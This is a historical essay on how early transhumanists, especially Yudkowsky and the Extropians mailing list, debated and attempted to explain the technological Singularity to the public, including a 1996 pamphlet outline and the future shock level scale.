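# Persuading the general public about the Singularity: why it is hard and whether it is worth the effort

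## What the Singularity is and who wanted to tell the public about it

The technological Singularity is the point at which technology produces minds smarter than humans, after which change becomes very fast and hard to predict. Most people who write about it expect artificial intelligence to cause it, though improved brains or close links between brains and computers would also count. From the mid-1990s, a small number of people who expected it within a few decades argued, mostly by email, over whether to explain it to everyone else. In 1996, a few of them tried to write a pamphlet for the general public. Others wanted to approach only programmers and investors, and some thought publicity would bring ridicule or bans. Some of them still address the public in 2026, though now mostly to warn it.

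### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good gave the shortest argument. Suppose a machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than humans could, that one could design a still better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He also thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

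Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good had passed over the disturbing part. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would surpass humans about as far as humans have surpassed animals. Beyond that point, he wrote, the old models fail, and science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate past it ran into "an opaque wall across the future". He counted human extinction among the possible results, and not necessarily the worst of them. He said he would be surprised if the event came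 before 2005 or after 2030.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, argued from trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He extended the pattern to technology as a whole, arguing that each generation of tools helps to make the next, and estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years. At that pace, the rate is 1,024 times higher after a century, and the total progress over that century equals nearly 15,000 years at the starting rate. Kurzweil's own figure is 20,000 years, since he holds that the acceleration is itself accelerating. Much of the argument's popular force comes from that number, but overall progress has no agreed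 unit, whereas the computer speeds and prices were measured. As *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts, Kurzweil expects AI to match everything a human can do by 2029 and people to merge with it by 2045, and he treats the trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable.

These are different claims, and a populariser has to choose among them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, sorted them into schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He argued that their modest versions support one another: change accelerates, smarter minds would make the future stranger than gadgets alone could, and intelligence can improve intelligence. The strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends current trends to describe life in 2099 contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can predict what a greater mind will do, and also the strong version of Good's argument, in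 which progress departs from past trends as soon as machines do the designing. Kurzweil accepted neither limit. He thought humans could already say meaningful things about life after the Singularity, and that the new intelligence would continue human civilisation. A populariser who follows Kurzweil can therefore promise particular benefits that one who follows Vinge could not honestly promise.

Good's argument also leaves open how long the explosion would take. A hard takeoff is a rise to superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field) that happens too fast for society to react, while a soft takeoff is slow enough to allow a reaction. Yudkowsky has argued that the change would be sudden and the economist Robin Hanson that it would be more gradual and spread out, though both expect very fast change in the end, according to *What are the differences between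 a singularity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a soft takeoff people could watch events and respond in stages, but outreach about a hard one would have to teach them whatever they need to know beforehand.

Even enthusiasts disagreed about how to define the Singularity. Krieger, Forste and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, called it the moment when progress is fastest, just before physical limits slow it down, and gave 2035 as the most common guess for its beginning. To explain the date, they estimated that a brain handles about 10^17 bits per second, 50,000 times more than the 2 × 10^12 handled by the personal computers that could be bought for the cost of an engineer in 1998. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, 16 doublings close that gap in 32 years. The calculation leaves out software, which Vinge had expected to be the tricky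 part. Yudkowsky had a more basic complaint, that the FAQ defined a moment and drew no consequences from it.

Hanson (1998) tried to organize the discussion of Vinge's idea. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, published replies from the 13 who did, and then opened two weeks of debate to anyone on the Extropians' mailing list. He left readers to judge whether the exercise had worked.

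### The groups

The Extropians were the first organised audience for these ideas. Max More and Tom Morrow, two graduate students in California, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, followed by a mailing list in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hold that humans may and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death, and most were also libertarians. The Observer (1995) found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into an apartment in Culver City. The sociologist James Hughes, a sympathetic critic from the left, reported that the list had drawn thousands of subscribers in ten years, most of whom never met another Extropian. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) cites a poll of Extropians from early 2002 in which more than 80% were male, more than half were under 30, and 56% were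 libertarian or anarchist. On average, they expected the next great upheaval in human affairs in 2017. The group was not representative of the public, yet the people who drafted messages for the public came largely from it.

The World Transhumanist Association was an attempt to do better on that point. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded it in early 1998. In *Announcement*, Bostrom (1998) gave its mission as turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline and making the public aware of the benefits "but also the risks" of the coming technologies. The founders also wanted to be rid of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in earlier gatherings, Bostrom wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. By 2002 the association had 1,500 basic members, according to Hughes. It is now called Humanity+. Its membership remained unusual. In *Transhumanists as Nihilists*,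 a hostile commentary on the association's third member survey, Reynolds (2008) noted that 90% of respondents were men and that almost a third expected an abrupt, cataclysmic social change across the world by 2040. Bostrom also described transhumanists as divided over whether any sudden change was coming.

The people most committed to the Singularity split off into their own group. In April 1999 Yudkowsky set up a mailing list for "Singularitarians", a word that then meant people working to bring the Singularity about. He thought the Extropians talked brilliantly about the far future but did nothing. Under the list's charter, *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999), every new member needed his approval. He hoped to attract Internet tycoons, AI researchers and science-fiction authors, and expected to relax the standards for any millionaire with a slight interest, because the movement had plenty of brains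 but not much money. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), followed in July 2000. The SL4 mailing list and later LessWrong also grew up around his work. SL4 was named after the highest level on his scale of how much future shock a person can bear, and LessWrong is a website about reasoning where many readers first encountered the argument about AI.

### Memes and memetic engineering

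Members of these groups usually spoke of memes rather than publicity or education. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), long before it was used for Internet jokes. He meant anything that passes from mind to mind by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots, much as a gene passes from body to body. In *Memes, Meta-Memes and Politics*, the engineer Keith Henson (1988) applied the analogy to politics and treated beliefs as infections, some useful and some deadly. His main example was a prank he started as a student at the University of Arizona in the 1960s, when he wrote "Druid" on the registration card that asked for his religion. Friends copied him, and variants such as Reformed Druids and Zen Druids appeared. By his account, about a fifth of the student body claimed to be some kind of Druid at the peak. Then the administration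 dropped the question for four years, no new students picked up the joke, and it died out.

Memetics had an obvious appeal for Extropians. The FAQ by Krieger and colleagues included *The Selfish Gene* among its ten recommended basic books and listed memetics, along with cryonics and artificial intelligence, as a typical Extropian enthusiasm. Extropians already explained life and markets by variation and selection, and they could explain their own obscurity the same way, by saying that their idea was sound but did not spread well in its present form. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist whom Hughes quotes, had explained the Extropians' success in these terms in 1994, writing that their version of transhumanism was better than its rivals at organising its "hosts". Henson had said outright that understanding how beliefs spread would help promote the more rational ones.

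This leads naturally to memetic engineering, which means designing both the content and the presentation of an idea so that it spreads. Hale-Evans (1995), in *Memetics*, listed many "hooks" that help a belief spread, such as promises of reward, humour, novelty, threats, simplicity, an explanation for everything, and a command to pass the belief on. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and a leading Extropian, posted a ten-step "Memetic Toolkit" to the list. It begins with listening, moves on to finding common ground and igniting curiosity, and reaches "Engineer a Meme" only in the last step. Most of that is ordinary good advice about talking to strangers. Memetics had little to offer as a science of persuasion. Henson conceded that it is circular to say catching ideas become common because they are catching, and looked to human evolution for a better answer. Hale-Evans suggested measuring how contagious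 a text is by counting its uses of the verb "to be", but reported no trial of the method. The vocabulary did lead its users to look for the fault in the wording when outreach failed.

### From hastening the Singularity to warning about it

In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity "as fast as possible". His charter for the mailing list included "Popularizing the Singularity" among the permitted topics, with the subject tag MEME. It ruled out discussing whether a future is desirable in principle, and allowed ethics only when it bore on an immediate decision or was worth popularising. His longer strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*, set a target date of 2010 and explained why 2005 would be better.

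The hurry came partly from fear. That plan defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed intelligent life in the Solar System, and its goal was to create at least one greater-than-human mind powerful enough to prevent such a catastrophe. Superintelligence was expected to save humanity, much as in Good's opening sentence, so delay was dangerous. By 2001 the emphasis had begun to shift. *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document by Yudkowsky from the Singularity Institute, addressed how to build an AI that would be benevolent towards people, which implied that an AI might not be. In the following years he and the institute came to see superintelligence itself as the most likely cause of the catastrophe, and MIRI now warns the general public of that danger.

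This required very little change to the underlying argument. Good's loop still runs and the machine still ends up far more intelligent than its makers, but the expectation about what it will do has reversed. The old difficulties of outreach therefore carried over to the new message. Yudkowsky complained of one in 2007, when he wrote that people who hear of the Singularity at third hand, through a blogger's remarks on a press report, miss all the arguments and conclude that it is a "geek religion".

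### Three questions that ran together

Outreach raises three separate questions, which people in these disputes tended to argue about as though they were one. The first is whether the public can be persuaded, which is a factual question about listeners. The second is whether persuasion would change anything, which is a question about how technology develops. The third is whether people have a right to be told, which is a moral question, and the answer could be yes even if nobody listened and nothing changed.

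Kurzweil argued that people who judge by recent experience, including experts, underestimate long-term progress because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. If he is right, a better explanation might persuade them. The record of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of later revival, is discouraging. Robert Ettinger made the case to the public in a 1962 book, but four decades later, Bostrom wrote, the practice was still a fringe pursuit with a macabre reputation. However, cryonics requires people to spend money and make arrangements for their own bodies, which is much more than accepting an idea. Vinge expected the idea of the Singularity to become commonplace without any campaign, because the signs of it would multiply.

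Vinge was much less hopeful that belief would matter. He argued that even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, work would continue, because each step brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. Hughes thought this was part of the attraction for libertarians, since a Singularity that arrives regardless requires no collective action. Yet in 2001 the Extropians launched a political action group, the Progress Action Coalition, to fight opponents of new technology, which makes sense only if opponents can slow it down. Vinge also left a gap in his argument when he wrote that small things trigger avalanches and that people still have the freedom to set the starting conditions. If so, persuading the few people who set those conditions could matter a great deal, and far more than persuading everyone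 else. Yudkowsky chose the members of his list on roughly that basis.

If the Singularity may end in human extinction, the people at risk have a right to hear about it, however little they can do. The founders of the World Transhumanist Association came closest to asserting this right when their declaration of principles called for forums where people can "rationally debate what needs to be done". Respecting it requires a different kind of text from an engineered meme, which succeeds when people pass it on. Henson warned that what helps a meme spread may not serve the person who spreads it. People who are owed the truth about a danger or a benefit also need to know the objections and how uncertain the dates are, even if including these makes the message less likely to spread.

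## The 1996 attempt to write a Singularity pamphlet for everyone

In November 1996, a subscriber to the Extropians' mailing list urged the others to make their ideas spread like wildfire by recruiting people with a talent for spreading memes. On 30 November, Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, instead asked the list in *Extropian Form Letter* to help him plan a letter, article or pamphlet that would introduce "the untutored" to the Singularity. He wanted an outline rather than a finished text, so that any Extropian could write it up in their own way and publish it somewhere different. His first version had 15 points and the title "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough".

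A few hours later Yudkowsky told the list that the "sole goal" was for the meme to "infect a majority of the human race ASAP". "Infect" was an ordinary word among people who, like Henson, thought of beliefs as infections. The discussion lasted little more than a day, but it already included most of the later quarrels about outreach.

### The outline

Yudkowsky had a reason for each part of the title. He used the end of history to grab attention and the year 2025 to make the matter seem urgent. He added "If We're Smart Enough" so that readers wouldn't group the text with religious prophecies of the apocalypse or with what he called tired doomsday memes, such as the greenhouse effect.

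The text would begin with computers, and point 1 was that they double in power every two "subjective" years, meaning years of thinking time for whoever designs them. Yudkowsky called this the easiest argument to understand. He had used it two weeks earlier against Hanson, who had suggested that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that each step takes longer than the last. Yudkowsky gave only the premises and the result, but the steps are easy to fill in. Suppose researchers double the power of computers every two years, and then computers become as capable as the researchers and take over the work. The first doubling takes them two years. The computers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are, so on paper computing power becomes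 infinite at four years. The tenth doubling would come about a day and a half before then.

Other Extropians had already attacked the argument when Yudkowsky proposed to open a pamphlet with it. Hanson replied in two lines that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why computer power should double every two subjective years. The second objection is more damaging, because a factory takes time to build however fast its designers think. Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, denied that computer power was still doubling even in ordinary years. He complained that memory was hardly getting faster, and that his old home machine had started up in about a second while his new one needed "ugly incantations" before he could do any work. The prices and speeds that Kurzweil later collected are evidence against Leitl's claim, but they do not resolve Hanson's objections.

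After covering computers, the pamphlet briefly stated that intelligence can improve intelligence, then introduced the word "Singularity", because a snappy name with a simple definition helps an idea spread. Yudkowsky thought readers would by then be asking whether the Singularity would affect them, so points 4 to 6 introduced the factions. He put the doomsday faction first because he thought doom was people's instinctive reaction, and one that "could be true". The threat would also hold their attention. The uploading faction, who hoped to move their minds into computers, came next to calm readers and make the Singularity attractive. He also gave a political reason: "We don't want federal bans on nanotech."

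The next four points covered nanotechnology, which here meant building things atom by atom. Yudkowsky thought it would be useless just to tell people that the Singularity would erase human society, so he wanted to show them a near-term technology that could replace the economy. Then he would admit to the "gray goo" problem, the possibility that tiny self-copying machines would consume the planet. He wrote that the reader "has a right to know" about this, and also that a threat to the planet grabs attention, though less so after many false alarms.

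The last five points returned to intelligence and its larger consequences. Smarter minds would make still smarter minds, human society would be replaced, and readers would have a purpose in the meantime. In *Sites*, an earlier post announcing his new web page on the subject, Yudkowsky (1996) had stated this "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He included it in the pamphlet because an idea stays in the mind better when other beliefs depend on it. His closing summary, and the one thing he wanted people to pass on, was that history is about to end.

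The pamphlet was to avoid the word "Extropian" unless it was necessary. Yudkowsky said its writers were packaging the idea of the Singularity and "not the cult phenomenon". He thought the idea would spread faster than Extropian culture because it was smaller, easier to remember and less vulnerable to attack. He also wanted to leave out individualism, since readers could follow the idea without it, and most references to books. In January 1997, when another subscriber asked how Extropian ideas could compete with authoritarian ones, he gave another reason for separating the idea from Extropianism. He predicted that if Extropianism ever became famous, people would keep the immortality and unlimited wealth, drop the libertarianism and intelligence enhancement, and add a war between good "Extropic" people and bad "Entropic" ones. A smaller idea has fewer parts to drop, though people can still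 add to it. Damien Sullivan, a subscriber who wrote from a Caltech address, doubted that the separation would help, remarking that some on the list found the strong version of the Singularity more cultish than Extropianism in general.

### Choosing a date

Hal Finney, a cryptographer, replied about four hours after the first post. He accepted that using the date 2025 might be dramatically effective but thought nobody could know how quickly the changes would come. People had been predicting breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s, he wrote, with almost no progress to show for it. Uploading needed advances in many fields at once, and the experiments might put conscious minds through painful or horrifying experiences, which could hold the research back. On nanotechnology, he thought it would be very hard to build an assembler, a machine that puts things together from atoms, without already having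 one. He also questioned the promise that life after the Singularity would be more meaningful, because nobody could know that if nobody could understand such a life. He still thought the outline was a plausible big picture and a good list of issues.

Yudkowsky dismissed all this. He answered that the Singularity might quite possibly arrive before the turn of the century, so the date in his title was more cautious than his own view. He wanted criticism of which points to include and in what order, "NOT NOT NOT the ideas themselves". That would have been sensible if the Extropians had agreed on the ideas, but he was asking Finney to help persuade billions of people of a timetable that Finney did not believe. Putting a year in the title also meant that readers would have reason to distrust the pamphlet if the year passed and the prediction failed. History did not end in 2025 and nobody had built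 a general-purpose assembler by then, although Finney's remark about AI had also become badly out of date.

Chris Hind liked the earlier date. Many people already believed that something would change the world in 2000, though they didn't know what, and Hind suggested attaching the Singularity to that expectation. This would have attracted an audience immediately, but the audience would have left just as quickly in January 2001. About half a minute later, another subscriber argued in a long message that the approaching millennium was a reason to drop the outline's main slogan.

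### Watson's criticism

Kennita Watson was a technical writer and long-standing Libertarian Party member who had run for office several times, so she had some practice presenting unpopular ideas to strangers. Only her reply did exactly what Yudkowsky had asked, going through the outline almost point by point.

Watson thought "History is about to end" would be lost among the "crackpots standing on streetcorners" with signs announcing the end. Yudkowsky had foreseen this danger and put "If We're Smart Enough" in his title to prevent it. But he left those words out of the summary in point 15, which was the part he expected people to remember and repeat. Watson expected people to forget everything except the catchphrase, and she feared that it might lead "some nut, or some group of nuts" to try to wipe out humanity. Nobody on the list could say how likely that was. Still, anyone who hopes to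 reach billions of people has to consider the strangest of them, and a more successful campaign reaches more such people.

Her main complaint was that the text offered readers nothing they wanted. "The end of history; just what I wanted," she wrote, and asked to hear about the beginning of a better one. Although she was an Extropian who hoped to live indefinitely, she did not find uploading attractive, because she liked having a body. Yudkowsky described the economy being replaced, but she wanted it transformed into one of abundance. She would have cut the grey goo ("Alarmism is for missionaries") and listed doomsday second of the three factions, between utopia and realism, because people notice the first and last items in a list. She said his description left her in no hurry to reach the Singularity. She also noticed that he called the improvement of intelligence an easy argument in point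 2 but a hard one to convey in points 11 and 12. She advised starting with something small, such as a chip that connects to the brain and helps with arithmetic or memory.

Yudkowsky gave way on much of this the following afternoon, in replies to an unnamed critic who was evidently Watson. He called the criticism the only practical advice he had received. He agreed to speak of new beginnings, though he worried that people would now confuse the Singularity with New Age beliefs. He also agreed to discuss leaving the body only when there was a good reason. A text could praise upgrading, but should not mention anything being taken away. He conceded only the wording, since in the same message he said he did not think people would have a choice about uploading, except in the sense that they would be so smart by then that the right choice would be obvious.

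One objection from Yudkowsky's critic was that people want to be at the helm and not "overrun by a juggernaut". Yudkowsky could think of no way around this "without just plain lying", and proposed to soften it by writing that "WE will have powers beyond OUR imagination".

### The opening, rewritten

Nobody posted a draft, but it is easy to see what the two approaches would have produced. An opening that follows Yudkowsky's points 1 to 6 might read like this:

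> History ends in 2025, if we're smart enough. Computers double in power every two years. When they do the research themselves, the next doubling will take one year, then six months, then three, and soon there will be minds as far above us as we are above mice. That moment is called the Singularity. Some people think it will kill us. Others plan to leave their bodies and live on as software.

Watson's corrections would turn it into something like this:

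> A better period of history could begin in your lifetime. A chip could help you remember every name and do any sum in your head. People with such help could invent better medicines and better chips. Machines that build with atoms could make food and houses cheap for everyone. Some people expect a paradise, some expect a disaster, and others think we can gain a great deal if we are careful. You can keep your body as it is.

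The second version is much more pleasant to read. It is also more accurate, because it gives no date that could prove wrong and says "could" where Yudkowsky's title said "ends". But it leaves out most of the Singularity. The argument that each improvement speeds up the next is reduced to the words "and better chips", and without that argument a reader has no reason to expect anything more dramatic than the usual new gadgets. The second version doesn't mention minds far above human ones or hint that humans might lose control, and it covers the disaster in three words in the middle of a sentence. Yudkowsky also could not have made the promise about the body without a private reservation.

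Watson's own criticism shows why the pamphlet was hard to write. She told Yudkowsky that he could not "show" anything about life after the Singularity, because the whole point was that nobody knows what lies on the other side, but she also told him to explain how people's lives would be unimaginably enriched. A writer can describe the chips, medicines and cheap houses, since they come before the Singularity or do not depend on it, but then the pamphlet promotes those products instead of the Singularity.

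### Memetic engineering and sales

Yudkowsky's critic told him that memetic engineering looked functionally equivalent to sales. "Almost, but not quite," Yudkowsky replied. He called a meme "a self-advertising product" because people have to remember it, keep it in the front of their minds and pass it on to others without a salesman. He added that the memetic engineer can redesign the content, not just the presentation.

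The first difference is real, but it is one of degree, since advertisers also hope that customers will repeat their slogans. The second should have worried Yudkowsky more than it did. A company can harmlessly replace a product that nobody wants, but the Singularity is a claim about the future, and readers' dislike of it doesn't change what will happen. Someone who redesigns the claim to make it spread can leave things out, but any other change will make it less true. He ran into this limit himself when he got to the juggernaut.

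The critic had challenged Yudkowsky to study the ideas Hitler spread, as perhaps the most virulent set on record. Yudkowsky answered that he knew how those worked and would not put self-righteousness into the Singularity meme "in any form or function", even if the meme died without it. But if he decided that the meme was bound to become self-righteous anyway, he might include a small dose himself, like a vaccination, to give it vitality and keep other kinds out. This was a large exception, because his own theory predicted that the case would arise. In the January 1997 exchange he argued that unpopular ideas mutate into popular ones, and that an idea stripped of moralising, resentment and self-righteousness has nothing left to drive it forward. He compared it to Marxism, which had removed the profit motive without replacing it. As a substitute, he proposed persuading people to value truth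 above everything else, a much bigger job than distributing a pamphlet.

### Who "everyone" was

Sullivan asked whether Yudkowsky was after the masses or "sophisticated technical people". At the line about infecting a majority of the human race, he asked how Bangladeshi and African peasants would respond to the package. The question was partly a joke, but it showed how poorly the outline suited its stated audience. Most people alive in 1996 had never owned a computer, yet the argument began with how fast computers improve and went on to reassure readers about moving into one. Watson's economy of abundance might have meant something to a poor farmer. Yudkowsky's reasons for his points assumed readers much like the Extropians, who had seen a lot of doomsday warnings and whose government might ban nanotechnology.

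Sullivan also doubted that the doubling of computer power was a good hook, because it was the easiest claim to dispute. Yudkowsky protested in capitals that this was memetic engineering and not philosophy. Sullivan, whose rule was "Snappy memes for simple minds. Sophisticated memes for sophisticated minds," replied that he was missing the point, because the most useful people to reach are also the most likely to think about what they read. If they find it silly to extend Moore's Law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) so far, Sullivan argued, they will doubt everything that follows.

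Yudkowsky's plan could have allowed for this, since he wanted different Extropians to publish different versions. But a researcher could come across the snappy version as easily as anyone else and judge the whole idea by it. One capable researcher put off by a bad argument could matter more than thousands of casual readers won over by it. By 2000 Yudkowsky had given up on reaching everyone at once and wanted to recruit programmers and investors first.

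Sullivan was also not sure he would want to spread the idea this way even if he believed in Yudkowsky's version of the Singularity, because the outcome might depend on the ideas of the people who brought it about. If Nazi scientists or paranoid survivalists got there first, he expected to die or to live under tight constraints, whereas "nice" people might spare him. A slogan about everyone getting to the Singularity as fast as possible does not favor nice people over the others.

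### What became of the pamphlet

The discussion soon wandered. Finney and Sullivan had both brought up Vinge's fiction, and by the morning of 1 December Yudkowsky was quoting Vinge and the novelist Larry Niven on how hard it is to write a character smarter than the author. The next day, other subscribers objected to the subject itself. Eric Watt Forste, one of the writers of the Extropian FAQ, was distressed that talk of the "Rapture" and of strategies for propagating memes had taken over the list. In *Singularity-worship*, Forste (1996) pointed out that nobody agreed on what the Singularity was, when it would come or whether it would be good. He was replying to Sandberg, who had written that the Singularity had no more real support than the inevitability of the dictatorship of the proletariat. Yudkowsky had little chance of convincing a majority of humanity if he could not convince the Extropians,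 who were about as receptive an audience as existed.

That evening Yudkowsky announced that he was going back to work and would mostly stop posting. In his farewell message, he said the list had given him two things, some pointers to pages about the brain and a "list of advertising rules". He said he had been popularising his work only while he was unable to do it. He did not mention the pamphlet, and nobody seems ever to have written one. Nobody seems to have tried the outline on anyone outside the group either, so all the predictions about how the public would react, including Watson's, remained guesses. Yudkowsky kept the advice, though, and a few years later he drew up his own rules for introducing the idea of the Singularity.

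The list went on guessing for a few more days. One subscriber, Peter McCluskey, found the Singularity a powerful motivator, because the more sudden it is, the easier it is to imagine one person making the difference between friendly and hostile machines. Sandberg replied that about 95% of people would react the other way. Hearing that individuals can change the entire future would frighten them into passivity, or into asking their politicians to make sure it never happened. The figure was a guess, but in August 1997 Yudkowsky (1997), in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, reported a real case. A professor had read his web page on the Singularity, liked it, and said, "Perhaps I'll retire". Yudkowsky had found it hard to believe that anyone could read about the Singularity and then sit back and wait for it. He now admitted that this could happen and asked how to present the idea so that it would not.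 Sandberg replied by distinguishing the passive optimist, who thinks things will get better, from the active one, who thinks "We can make things better". One professor proves little, but this reader understood and liked the page and still drew the opposite conclusion from the one Yudkowsky intended.

Within two years Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about part of the message, writing in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he had got "large chunks" of the web page wrong (Yudkowsky, 1998). In 1996 he had been sure that superintelligent beings would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one of them. He still expected them to be ethical, but no longer thought this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He wanted the Singularity regardless. If the pamphlet had worked as he hoped, most of the human race would have learned the earlier, more optimistic version, and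 he would have had no way to take it back.

### *The Spike*

One member of the list, the Australian novelist and critic Damien Broderick, did get the idea to a general audience. He wrote on the thread's second day that he was halfway through a book on the Singularity. He planned to call it *The Spike*, which he thought was shorter than Vinge's term and easier for people who weren't physicists or mathematicians. He and his publisher hoped for a "huge" audience, and he thought the new word might catch on too.

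The book came out in Australia in 1997, and Broderick (2012) later described it as the first book-length treatment of the subject. The early response was modest. Broderick (1997), in *THE SPIKE reviewed*, told the list that after several months he had given many "terrific" radio interviews but had seen surprisingly few reviews in newspapers and magazines. He called two of those reviews "venomous and patronising", including one by a former chairman of Australia's Commission for the Future. A favourable review then appeared in *The Age*, a leading Melbourne newspaper. Radio producers evidently found the subject entertaining, but the interviews don't show that listeners believed it.

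An American edition followed in 2001 with a new subtitle, *How Our Lives Are Being Transformed by Rapidly Advancing Technologies*. Black Gate's obituary *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* gives the original as *Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future*. The change was close to what Watson had recommended, since it replaced the unimaginable with the reader's own life. Publishers Weekly, in a review headed *THE SPIKE*, thought the book might bring the debate to a more mainstream audience, but suspected that its vocabulary was still too specialised for the average reader, despite the conversational tone. Broderick had nearly 400 pages to explain his ideas, while Yudkowsky had wanted to do it in a pamphlet. Broderick's simpler word, "Spike", did not catch on either, and people kept saying "Singularity".

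## Future shock levels and the rules for introducing the idea

The 1996 outline gave every reader the same 15 points in the same order. In 1999 Yudkowsky published a short web page, *Future Shock*, named after Alvin Toffler's 1970 bestseller about the distress people feel when too much changes too quickly. The page sorted readers into five future shock levels, SL0 to SL4, by how radical a technology they could consider calmly. Yudkowsky gave examples of the technologies at each level and of the people comfortable with them.

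| Level | Technologies | People |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Technology in everyday use | The average person, TV presenters, journalists, politicians |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred, the frontiers of technology as *Wired* magazine presented them | Scientists, programmers, early adopters, novelty-seekers |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, exploring other planets, major genetic engineering, new "alien" cultures | The average science-fiction fan |
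| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, minor intelligence enhancement, uploading, intergalactic exploration | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| SL4 | The Singularity, Jupiter brains (computers as large as planets), Powers (Vinge's name for superintelligent beings), the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians and hardly anyone else |

A person's level depends on which ideas leave them calm, so a politician who has read about uploading and found it horrifying is still at SL0. Yudkowsky also predicted how people react to ideas above their level. Ideas one level up produce enthusiasm, and ideas two levels up produce a strong reaction, either for or against. Ideas three levels up frighten people, and ideas four levels up might provoke extreme hostility toward the speaker. A speaker can therefore bring up medical immortality, but not nanotechnology, with someone who still worries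 about virtual reality.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky turned this into a general rule that writers should minimise jumps of more than two levels. A science-fiction fan at SL2 can go straight to the Singularity. A programmer at SL1 can get as far as nanotechnology and human-level AI. The general public, at SL0, can get only as far as very long lives and trips to other planets, and nobody can explain the Singularity using only those ideas. Yudkowsky conceded that writers cannot say much about the Singularity below SL3, so a campaign for the general public might have to impose a jump of three levels. By his own reckoning, that frightens people and still leaves them one level short of the Singularity. This was one reason for the plan to recruit programmers and investors first.

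Yudkowsky also wrote that future shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad, so an article should contain enough to interest readers and little more. For readers at SL1 or SL2, he advised covering nanotechnology and AI but not Powers. The article should explain that nobody can predict what enhanced minds would do, but leave out Good's feedback loop, in which such minds would keep enhancing themselves. That loop is the core of the argument. He made an exception for writers who needed to shock readers quickly and had no space to build up to it, who could use the argument about doubling computer speeds from the 1996 outline, which he had found "fairly effective".

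The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology, recommended the scale to its readers as "a key tool of memetic engineering". It told them they had probably found their own level if the levels below it seemed boring and those above it seemed flaky. It thought careful wording could move people up the scale and that the ideas at SL4 would benefit from more "newbie-friendliness", though it did not endorse any level as correct.

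Yudkowsky offered no survey to support the levels, and one scale may not be able to rank people's reactions. Watson was an Extropian, which puts her at SL3, yet she disliked uploading, which is also at SL3. Someone else may welcome a cure for ageing and be appalled by genetically engineered children, though both are at SL2. The scale ranks technologies by how much change they would bring, while people often object to them for other reasons, such as religion or disgust. A danger can also be enormous but familiar. Most people at SL0 can picture a nuclear war, whereas users of the scale have put asteroid strikes at SL2 and runaway AI at SL4.

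### First-, second- and third-step documents

Yudkowsky proposed introducing the shocking ideas in stages. Scientific training teaches writers to mention every possible objection, he wrote in the plan, but a magazine article has no room for that, and the complete set of ideas would send some readers "screaming into the night, maybe literally". Journalists with high standards would answer that leaving out part of an idea to make a better impression is a form of lying. Yudkowsky thought this objection would have been hard to dispute in 1990, but by 2000 a printed article could include a Web address, so he treated the article and everything it led to as one document.

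Yudkowsky divided this larger document according to how readers reach its parts. First-step documents are magazine articles, television interviews and any web pages that outside sites link to. Most of their audience has never heard of the Singularity. Some people lose interest partway, others finish but look no further, and a few go on to second-step documents, the pages that the article names. From there they follow links that interest them to third-step documents, which are all the other pages on the subject. He cared most about the readers who keep coming back, because the movement needed them in its early years.

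He admitted that he had not yet rewritten his own pages to fit the plan. He intended to make his FAQ on the meaning of life a first-step document. "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he had filled with as much future shock as he could, belonged to the second step. The plan itself was a third-step document, and so was *Singularity Analysis*. In the latter he conceded that a self-improving AI could get stuck, "quite possibly exactly at human intelligence levels", but readers who followed the steps in order would not reach that concession until the third.

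The steps are hard to keep apart, because readers tell their friends about an article and reporters quote from it. Yudkowsky learned this "the hard way" when a sympathetic writer quoted only the exciting last paragraph of a careful argument. He concluded that everything in a first-step document should be harmless even if people repeat only the highlights, in the wrong order. This rule excludes any alarming point that readers can accept only with its explanation, including most of the risks.

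### Invariance under the whole story

The scheme is honest only if the first-step document, though incomplete, is honest. Yudkowsky's test for this was "invariance under the whole story". A writer may leave out details, but the remaining logic and emotions must still hold once the reader knows everything, so that people who read on don't feel the first document was a lie. The writer must also not state anything they disbelieve, or appeal to an emotion they would not rely on themselves.

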